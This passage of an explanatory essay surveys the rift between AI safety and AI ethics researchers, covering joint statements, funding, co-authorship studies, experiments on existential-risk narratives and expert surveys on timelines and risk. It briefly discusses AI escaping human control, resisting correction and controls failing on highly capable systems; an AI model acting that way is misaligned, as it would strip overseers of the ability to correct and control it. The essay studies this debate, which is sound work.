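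They used history to argue that quarrelling does harm. In 2003 a public argument between two experts on nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left people with a caricature of the field, and researchers missed a chance to influence policy together. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, however, agreed on concrete aims and kept in touch with both American officials and Soviet scientists. Their work helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These examples make the argument plausible, but three hand-picked cases (the third was the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering) cannot show how often united experts succeed, and experts can also unite behind a bad policy.

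Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. If people stop discussing their reasons too early, they may miss a better policy that arguing would have led them to. The worst outcome is an agreement on words alone. Everyone can support "responsible AI development", but the phrase doesn't specify which tests a company should run. The vaguer Asilomar principles had this problem.

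The evidence on whether these proposals worked is mixed. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra, 2023) still found the ethics and regulatory communities "struggling to agree on how to think two thoughts at the same time". In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (September 2026), Sinha complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the public conversation about AI that month, and that this had happened about once a year since 2023. Crawford had made a similar complaint ten years earlier.

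Practical cooperation has been easier. Stix and Maas pointed to the campaign on military AI, in which people with near-term and long-term concerns had worked together for years. That campaign began before anyone proposed an incompletely theorised agreement, so it shows that the two groups can cooperate, but not that academic papers lead them to do so. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a more recent example, a coalition around the Future of Life Institute. Its demands included labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm.

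These demands are specific enough to become laws, and people can support them without believing in superintelligence. The demand for labels resembles Etzioni's 2017 rule that an AI system should make clear that it is not human. But the alliance of political and religious groups did not reconcile researchers. When Sinha complained six months later, the argument over which dangers deserve attention was just as intense.

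### What did almost everyone take for granted?

People who disagree may still share assumptions that neither side questions. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, looked for such assumptions in seven public statements about ethical AI, issued between December 2015 and May 2018. These were the Montreal and Toronto Declarations and statements from OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (a group founded by large technology companies), the Center for Humane Technology, a research community on fairness in machine learning, and the police-equipment company Axon. The sample did not include the Asilomar principles.

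Greene and colleagues used frame analysis, a method of studying how a text presents some problems and solutions as common sense and leaves others out. One of them read the statements and labeled passages, using "expertise", for example, for a passage that stressed academic credentials. The other two reviewed the themes that emerged and looked for exceptions, and the team reread the texts when something did not fit.

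They found that all seven statements treated AI as inevitable, leaving people to decide only whether to build it well or badly. The Partnership on AI, for instance, wrote that AI would "undoubtedly" disrupt the labour market. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups had helped to write, came closest to offering an alternative when it advised companies to "consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination was too high.

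The statements also put experts in charge, mainly technical ones and sometimes lawyers. The Partnership distinguished experts, who would give guidance, from other "stakeholders", whose concerns it would listen to. Greene and colleagues summarised the difference: "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." Axon's ethics board could advise the company but could not veto a product. The statements covered good design at length but included very little about the business decisions that determine what companies design.

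This leaves out the question of whether anyone should build a system at all, which Nabil Hassein, a technologist and organiser, raised about facial recognition. Researchers had found that the software made more mistakes with dark-skinned faces, and Microsoft responded by making its software more accurate for them. Hassein asked whether Black people would benefit from systems that could reliably identify them, given how the police had used surveillance in the past.

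Seven statements are a small sample, and most came from organisations of people who build AI, so it is not surprising that they did not propose to stop building it. The study also doesn't show what individual researchers believed in private. But the sample included both OpenAI, which was preparing for AGI, and groups concerned with discrimination by existing systems, so it is reasonable evidence that futurists and presentists shared some assumptions.

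The assumption that "AI is coming" can mean that it will come whatever anyone does, or that it will probably come if companies and governments carry on as they are. There was good evidence for the second claim in 2017, since companies were spending heavily on AI and it was improving. The first claim is much harder to defend, because governments have restricted other technologies. People who confuse the two may treat the development of AI as inevitable when it is a choice.

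The assumption about experts is partly right, because measuring how often a face-recognition program makes mistakes takes technical knowledge. But that knowledge does not settle whether the police should use the program, as Crawford told the engineers at NIPS in 2017.

### Do critics repeat the sales pitch?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises a 2021 accusation by Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, that critics often exaggerate the power of the technologies they attack because this makes the dangers look larger. Vinsel called this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it.

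*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives an example. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition software could help governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. But there is little reason to think a camera can reliably read emotions. By warning that the product would work too well, Merkley supported the manufacturers' main claim about it. This could help them sell it to schools or employers, where it might harm people by misreading their emotions.

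The charge can apply to either camp. Warning that a company's next model might destroy humanity implies that the company makes extraordinarily powerful products, and warning that software will soon replace half of all workers makes the software sound like a good investment. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* recounts Vinsel's later complaint that academics who said they cared about harm kept studying fashionable new inventions that had not yet hurt anyone, instead of things that were already hurting people.

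This is good advice about evidence, since a critic can't learn much about what a product can do from its advertisements alone. But a claim isn't false just because a company would like people to believe it. Oil companies and climate scientists both say, correctly, that oil contains a great deal of energy. In 2017, a critic who assumed that computers would soon write software and hold long conversations was right, even though the critic was repeating the industry's hopes.

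A fair warning, unlike criti-hype, is supported by evidence that does not come from the seller. Merkley's warning lacks such evidence. The fear of superintelligence dates back to at least 1965, when Good described an intelligence explosion and there was no AI industry to promote. That doesn't make the fear correct, but it means critics did not simply copy it from advertisements.

Vinsel still holds the same view of hype. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from a talk to historians that November, he argued that people were taking up generative AI, which produces text and images, "in the most normal way imaginable". His title refers to the best-known recent attempt to say what kind of technology AI is.

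### Normal technology or superintelligence?

Two long publications from April 2025 soon became shorthand for opposite views of the future. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world, and rejected the habit of treating AI as "akin to a separate species". *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger effect over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had.

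This division differs from the one Baum described in 2017. Narayanan and Kapoor had written a book about AI products that did not work, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they said they were turning from the present to the medium-term future. Both groups now wanted people to think ahead and cared about the effects on society, but they disagreed about what AI would become and how fast.

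They also disagreed about what holds progress back, much as Chollet and Yudkowsky had in 2017. Kokotajlo's group expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI could do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the outside world to limit the pace because, in their view, a system has to learn from real use, which takes time, and businesses then have to learn to trust it and reorganise their work around it. They predicted that people would still do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years.

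Their guide included a section on why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find. Yet in November 2025 both sides signed a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop that July, where several of them spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised not to find one.

They did this partly by defining terms carefully. They used "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. Kokotajlo and two co-authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor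 did not expect it any time soon, and doubted that anyone could build it in a laboratory without long experience of the real world.

Part of this agreement is conditional. People can agree about what an event would do and still disagree about whether to prepare for it. The condition also makes the claim that AI is a normal technology harder to refute, because a sudden leap to strong AGI would count as an exception. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI broke the pattern. The prediction about jobs is a more useful test because it could turn out to be plainly wrong.

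The practical part of the joint statement is more impressive. All the signatories agreed that alignment was unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed letting current AI control critical systems on its own. They wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and the law to protect employees who reported problems. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though only Kokotajlo's group thought an explosion likely.

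This is very close to what Stix and Maas had proposed. The two sides support the same measures for different reasons, and most of the measures are concrete. But they still disagree on an important point, whether other controls can help manage AI when alignment is imperfect. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is true only of weaker systems, and expect such controls to fail as machines become much more capable than people. This continues the argument between LeCun and Russell about whether a very capable machine would let people correct it.

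None of the joint statement's eleven points addresses whether anyone should build strong AGI at all, an omission Greene and colleagues might have noticed. Other writers rejected the terms of the debate. In a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), the education writer Audrey Watters objected to the word "normal". Farrell and Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), mocked authors who treated AGI as a philosopher's stone that would dissolve every human institution. But the public debate settled into two sides, as it had in 2017. The Ezra Klein Show introduced its October 2026 interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, with the question of whether AI was an "alien mind" or something more normal.

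Opponents who agree can both be wrong, even though each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to "independently discover new science". A year after they signed, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A defender of the forecast could reply that mathematics is a special case, since a proof needs no laboratory, or that people still chose the problems. Even so, the forecast looked much too cautious in at least one field, more than two years before its deadline.

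## How do careers, funding and competition for attention divide researchers?

Researchers also have to find jobs, win grants and keep the respect of their colleagues. These pressures can lead people who have read the same papers to work on different problems, and eventually to think of each other as opponents. The pressures help explain why the quarrel has lasted so long, but they are not evidence about who is right.

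### The cost of sounding like science fiction

AI's reputation fell in the late 1980s, which gave researchers reason to worry about their own. Membership of the field's main scientific society shrank, settling at between 4,000 and 5,000 by 1996. Nilsson recalls colleagues arguing that critics had once mocked AI for its "flossiness", and that researchers, having finally made solid progress, should "not risk losing our respectability". Many of them therefore worked on "weak AI", meaning programs that help people think, and avoided "strong AI", the attempt to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Nilsson thought this caution was stifling.

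The worry predates the winters, though they made it worse. When Nilsson interviewed for a job at the research institute SRI in 1961, a researcher there warned him against joining its work on neural networks, because it was "premature" and could damage his reputation. Many computer scientists at the time regarded all of AI as a fringe activity that sheltered charlatans. Anyone in the field who talked about human-level machines strengthened these critics' case, which was a problem for everyone else in it.

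The man at SRI was wrong about neural networks, which are the basis of today's AI, but his warning may still have been sensible career advice. The image-recognition contest that convinced most of the field came 51 years after that interview, which is longer than most careers.

Ordinary scientific standards have a similar effect because they reward testable work, which, as Baum noted, most AI researchers prefer. Someone who builds a better image classifier can test it on new pictures this week and publish the result, while someone with a theory about controlling a superintelligence cannot, so a hiring committee may prefer the first candidate without being prejudiced against the second. These standards serve most of science well because they weed out ideas that nobody can check. But they also mean that few specialists will study a danger before they can test it, and outsiders may then take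 the shortage of papers as a sign that experts see no danger.

The same thing has happened in nanotechnology, the engineering of things a few billionths of a metre across. *Time Matters* (Selin, 2006) drew on 17 interviews with people including entrepreneurs and the heads of research programmes. Eric Drexler had made the field famous in 1986 with a book about what tiny machines might eventually do, such as eating cancer cells in a patient's blood. Selin found that Drexler was thinking more than 20 years ahead and his colleagues less than five.

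Drexler's colleagues found his ideas far-fetched, and they were also judged against his promises. A chemist who has spent three years improving a coating does not want a politician to ask why there are still no machines that eat cancer. The president of the Foresight Institute, which educates people about nanotechnology, told Selin that the public "doesn't care how hard it is for the guy in the lab". Selin thinks Drexler lost his reputation and his place among nanotechnologists because of the clash. AI researchers who remembered the AI winters had the same reason as Drexler's colleagues to resent predictions of superintelligence.

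The dispute also affected what the American government studied. According to The New Atlantis, a version of the country's nanotechnology bill called for a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible. A late change replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved, so the government lost a chance to find out whether Drexler was right. Some of his supporters blamed an industry group for the change.

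Seventeen interviews can show how people in a field talk about the future, but not how often scientists lose their standing by looking too far ahead. Scientists can also lose standing because their ideas are bad. Drexler's critics had technical objections too, so it is hard to know how much of the damage to his reputation came from his timescale.

### How separate are the two communities?

Many people who worried about advanced AI avoided these pressures by working outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how they built their own intellectual world, which freed them from academia's drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. People now usually speak of two overlapping communities. The AI safety community is associated with the failures of advanced systems, and the AI ethics community with the social harms of systems already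 in use.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues at Princeton study how the safety community formed. They trace many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. They also examine four things that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes.

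They ask readers to imagine a computer science student who wants to do some good. The student joins a university club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows debates about the future of humanity on online forums. After graduating, the student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading papers from those forums about how to make the models safer. By then, the student's friends, reading and reasons for choosing a career have all come from one community.

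Someone in that position might find it hard to notice a mistake that everyone else was making. But physics students also learn from people who believe in physics, and nobody thinks this discredits physics. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their work cannot show whether safety researchers are more closed to outsiders than ethics researchers are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared the AI safety and ethics communities by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference series, held between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Then they used a language model to remove papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. They classed a paper as safety if it contained only safety terms, ethics if it contained only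 ethics terms, and mixed if it contained both. They classed authors the same way, and studied the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers.

They found that only 16.9 percent of the links between co-authors crossed the divide between the two communities. If people in two groups of similar size chose their co-authors at random, about half of the links would cross it.

This is good evidence of a divide, but the figure may hide many of the people in the middle. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links were with each other, as were 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links. For every 100 links across the divide, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 percent, stay within one community. The numbers fit exactly without a third group, which suggests that the calculation either left out the mixed authors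 or assigned them to a side. Yet Roytburg and Miller counted 51 percent of the 4,564 authors as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also argue, less convincingly, that the two communities depend on a few go-betweens. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people connect researchers, whatever they work on.

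The distances between researchers are also smaller than Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" suggests. The table shows how many pairs of authors are linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships.

| Pair of authors | Share within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| One safety researcher and one ethics researcher | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5 percent of the safety–ethics pairs would have been this close, so there is a gap. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be this close to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to be loosely connected in general, to each other as well as to safety researchers.

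The subjects that AI ethics and AI safety researchers study may be moving closer together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were much more likely to mention injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition, while the safety papers were more likely to mention catastrophes and hidden "backdoors" in software. But the two sets grew more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers became more like the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of this convergence may be an illusion, because researchers increasingly use AI tools that make all scientific writing sound alike.

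Both communities now study misleading benchmarks, weak regulation and the difficulty of explaining what an AI system is doing, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher might ask whether someone refused a loan gets an explanation they can use to challenge the decision, while a safety researcher might look inside the system for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that when the two groups ignore each other, each is likely to rediscover what the other already knows.

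None of this shows whether separation causes disagreement, because people who already disagree also tend to choose different colleagues.

### Who pays for the research?

Crawford wrote in 2016 that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted millions of dollars". Musk alone had given $10 million the year before. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, added more money through the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body. Ahmed and colleagues write that its grants strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities and gave them more influence over how other people think about AI. The fund closed after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the communities survived.

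Critics of the safety community see this money as a way to buy a research agenda. In December 2022, soon after the bankruptcy, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) described effective altruists as an overwhelmingly white and male group whose ideology was driving AI research and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems".

Technology companies fund AI research on a much larger scale, and their critics make a similar complaint. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" appear to limit what people can publish in mainstream computer science. In the best-known example, Google objected in 2020 to a paper about the dangers of large language models that Gebru, one of its researchers, had written with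 others. Gebru says Google then fired her, while Google says she resigned.

A single case cannot show how often this happens, but many people in the 2017 debate had employers with something at stake. LeCun worked for Facebook, Hassabis worked for a company that Google owned, and Ng had just left Baidu. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft when she wrote her 2016 article.

Knowing that a researcher works for a technology company such as Facebook does not tell us which way the researcher is likely to be biased. Critics of the idea of existential risk say it suits these companies, both as advertising and as a way to draw attention away from the harm they already do. People who fear superintelligence say the same companies have a motive to deny the danger, because a government that believed in it might stop their work. Both suspicions are reasonable, since a company can profit from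 seeming powerful but lose a fortune if regulators tell it to stop.

Even a clear motive would not refute an argument. If a company pays a chemist who says that its drinking water is safe, that is a good reason to have someone else test the water, but it does not show that the water is unsafe. Anyone can check Russell's reasoning about the coffee robot without knowing who paid for his research. Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for something. The governors could not see the advanced AI that had alarmed Musk, so it was fair to ask what he stood to gain.

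Money can also distort a field in which everybody is honest, because it affects which questions people study. Suppose a donor pays ten researchers to look for ways that AI could escape human control, and nobody pays for research on biased lending. Even if all ten reached correct conclusions, a reader of their papers would get a lopsided picture of what can go wrong. Somebody would have to pay for the missing research to correct that picture, because rejecting the ten papers would not help.

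### Is existential risk a distraction?

Crawford's article in *The New York Times* made the most lasting complaint in the debate, that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems" of existing AI. She mentioned both conferences and money, so she seems to have meant that this worry was using up researchers' time and funding as well as the public's attention.

The complaint returned in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied within days that they agreed with some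 of the letter's proposals, such as marking AI-generated media. But they accused its writers of fearmongering and of ignoring harm that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers.

In June the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article about how society judges extreme risks, disputed that view. The dispute also reached governments. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and its House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe but thought it less likely than cyber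 attacks or disinformation.

The complaint is worth taking seriously partly because stories about the end of the world are easy to tell. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that Bostrom and Tegmark had filled their books with wonderful stories, which made AGI "a very easy thing to talk about" but did not make it the greatest risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether stories about AI as a threat to humanity make people care less about existing problems. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one split equally between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms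 or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows the average effect of reading about existential risk. The last column shows how strong the evidence is after correcting for the large number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

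| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
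| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing an existential disaster. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, those ratings should have fallen.

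The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. It deserves attention because it only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the third experiment was larger and found a slight rise. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, which is why they corrected for the number of tests and repeated their experiments.

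Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Some campaigners have reached a similar conclusion about what worries the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public pressure for regulation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups that want the public to worry more about AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages worked.

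Some readers thought that Hoes and Gilardi had settled the matter. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful. In a statement from the University of Zurich, she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

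Her caution was justified, because the participants never had to choose between bias and extinction. They could give both the highest rating, but an editor can run only one lead story. If an article about extinction replaces one about biased software, readers lose what they would have learned about bias. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing does not measure that loss. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines in one sitting, not several years of news.

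Crawford's complaint was also about researchers, donors and officials, and an experiment on the public cannot show how they spend their money and time. To find out, someone would have to follow the grants, hearings and laws, and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction. The answer may differ among them. Musk gave his $10 million because he was afraid of superintelligence, and probably would not have spent it on biased court software otherwise. But a public research agency with a fixed budget has to take the money for a new safety programme from something else, and a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction has less time for facial recognition.

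## What have large surveys of AI researchers found since 2016?

People had been polling AI scientists about superintelligence for decades when Etzioni said in 2018 that worrying about it was a fringe argument among them. In 1972 the researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few "overwhelming".

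In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe Michie's poll and a larger one they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They sent the question to people at two sets of conferences, the members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

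| Group | Answered | Even chance of HLMI by (median) | Chance that the result is bad or extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

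Headlines reported the figures in the bottom row, that experts expected such machines by about 2040 and saw nearly a one-in-three chance that they would be bad for humanity. But about two-thirds of the answers came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh pointed out that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts, and that the largest group had come to a conference on AGI, a goal most researchers were not pursuing. The most-cited authors gave a lower but still substantial chance of a bad result, about one in five.

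Some sceptics declined to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of their averages. This makes little difference to the date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI, since only 4 percent answered "never". But 16.5 percent said there would never be a 90 percent chance, so the reported date of 2075 makes the group look more confident that HLMI would arrive than it was.

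### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted every researcher who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, rather than selecting people by their interests. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 answered, in May and June 2016. The results came out in May 2017, two months before Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled.

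The 2016 survey kept the term HLMI but defined it much more strictly, as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined forecast gave this a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061. A smaller group answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2138.

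The respondents disagreed a great deal, and their forecasts differed by where they had gone to university. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had taken it in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted the date. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad, so this was not simply a difference between laboratories in different countries. Both groups expected truck driving to be automated in about ten years, but the North Americans thought automating shop work would take twice as long as the Asians did.

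The survey does not show why. A gap remained in 2023, when people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The gap may have shrunk since 2016, but the two figures are not directly comparable because "everyone else" includes Europeans, whose 2016 forecasts were between those of the other two groups.

Grace and colleagues also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. Each respondent divided 100 percent probability among five outcomes. The median probabilities were 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 for good, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad and 5 for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The typical respondent was therefore optimistic but did not rule out catastrophe.

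A better test of Etzioni's remark is how respondents answered questions about Russell's argument that machines may pursue badly specified goals. Seventy percent thought the argument pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important. But 63 percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8 percent thought it was more valuable. Etzioni was therefore nearly right if he meant that few AI scientists thought the problem was urgent, but wrong if he meant that few took it seriously.

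Support for safety research in general was much wider. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give it more priority, and 12 percent wanted less. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, such as making programs easier to understand and studying public policy. Someone could want more of this work without believing that machines might ever escape human control.

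### How hundreds of forecasts become one date

Dates like 2061 come from averaging the researchers' forecasts, not from a typical researcher's answer. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three points, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. They fitted a smooth curve to the three points, which gave that person's probability for every year. Then they averaged all the curves and took the year when the average reached 50 percent.

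Suppose there are only three researchers, who think HLMI will become as likely as not in 2035, 2045 and 2150. Their curves might look like this:

| Chance of HLMI (all numbers invented) | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Second researcher | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| Third researcher | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Average | 28% | 42% | 50% |

The survey would report 2055, a date none of them gave. The median of their own dates is 2045, and the mean is about 2077. All three are reasonable summaries of the same opinions, so people comparing two surveys need to check that the numbers were calculated the same way. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces code that Tom Adamczewski has published for analysing the 2023 answers in other ways.

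An advantage of averaging the curves is that extreme sceptics count without dominating the result. If the third researcher had said "never", the average for 2055 would have fallen only from 50 to 47 percent. Anyone averaging dates instead would have to leave that answer out, as Müller and Bostrom did, or the mean would be infinite. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years.

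### What changed by 2023

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, it again surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added four more publication venues and offered everyone $50 for answering.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
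| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely good outcome (median chance) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome (median chance) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

(The last row follows the 2025 journal article, which gives 49 percent for 2016 where the original paper has 48.)

The expected date of HLMI hardly changed between the first and second surveys, which were six years apart, then moved 13 years earlier in the third, little more than a year later. The release of ChatGPT between the second and third surveys probably had a lot to do with this change, though nobody asked the respondents why they had changed their minds. The new venues don't explain it, because in 2023 respondents from the two original conferences gave almost exactly the same date as the others.

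Sarma and colleagues ask whether the new date reflects real progress or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The date forecast in 2023 was 24 years away, which fits the habit, but the dates forecast in 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 38 years away, too far to fit it. A forecast that always stayed 20 years ahead would also have moved later over time, and this one moved earlier. Researchers as a group therefore seem to have changed their minds, whether or not the change was justified.

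In 2022 and 2023 the researchers also predicted when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. These predictions moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The predicted date by which machines could do every occupation was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. Opinion therefore moved less steadily than it appears from the HLMI dates alone.

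Each round also reached different people, so the results don't track how individuals changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change could easily have been due to chance. A larger group in the same survey gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2060, very close to the AI Impacts figures for 2016 and 2022.

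Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect HLMI sooner but did not become more worried about it. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent, while the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent. The share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. The 2019 survey included much the same question and found a lower median of 2 percent.

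The clearest change since 2016 was in how researchers saw the problem Russell described. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the full results, and the next table compares them with those from 2016.

| View of Russell's problem | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem, or not an important one | 30% | 14% |
| Harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Less valuable to work on today than other problems | 63% | 30% |
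| As valuable | 28% | 39% |
| More valuable | 8% | 31% |

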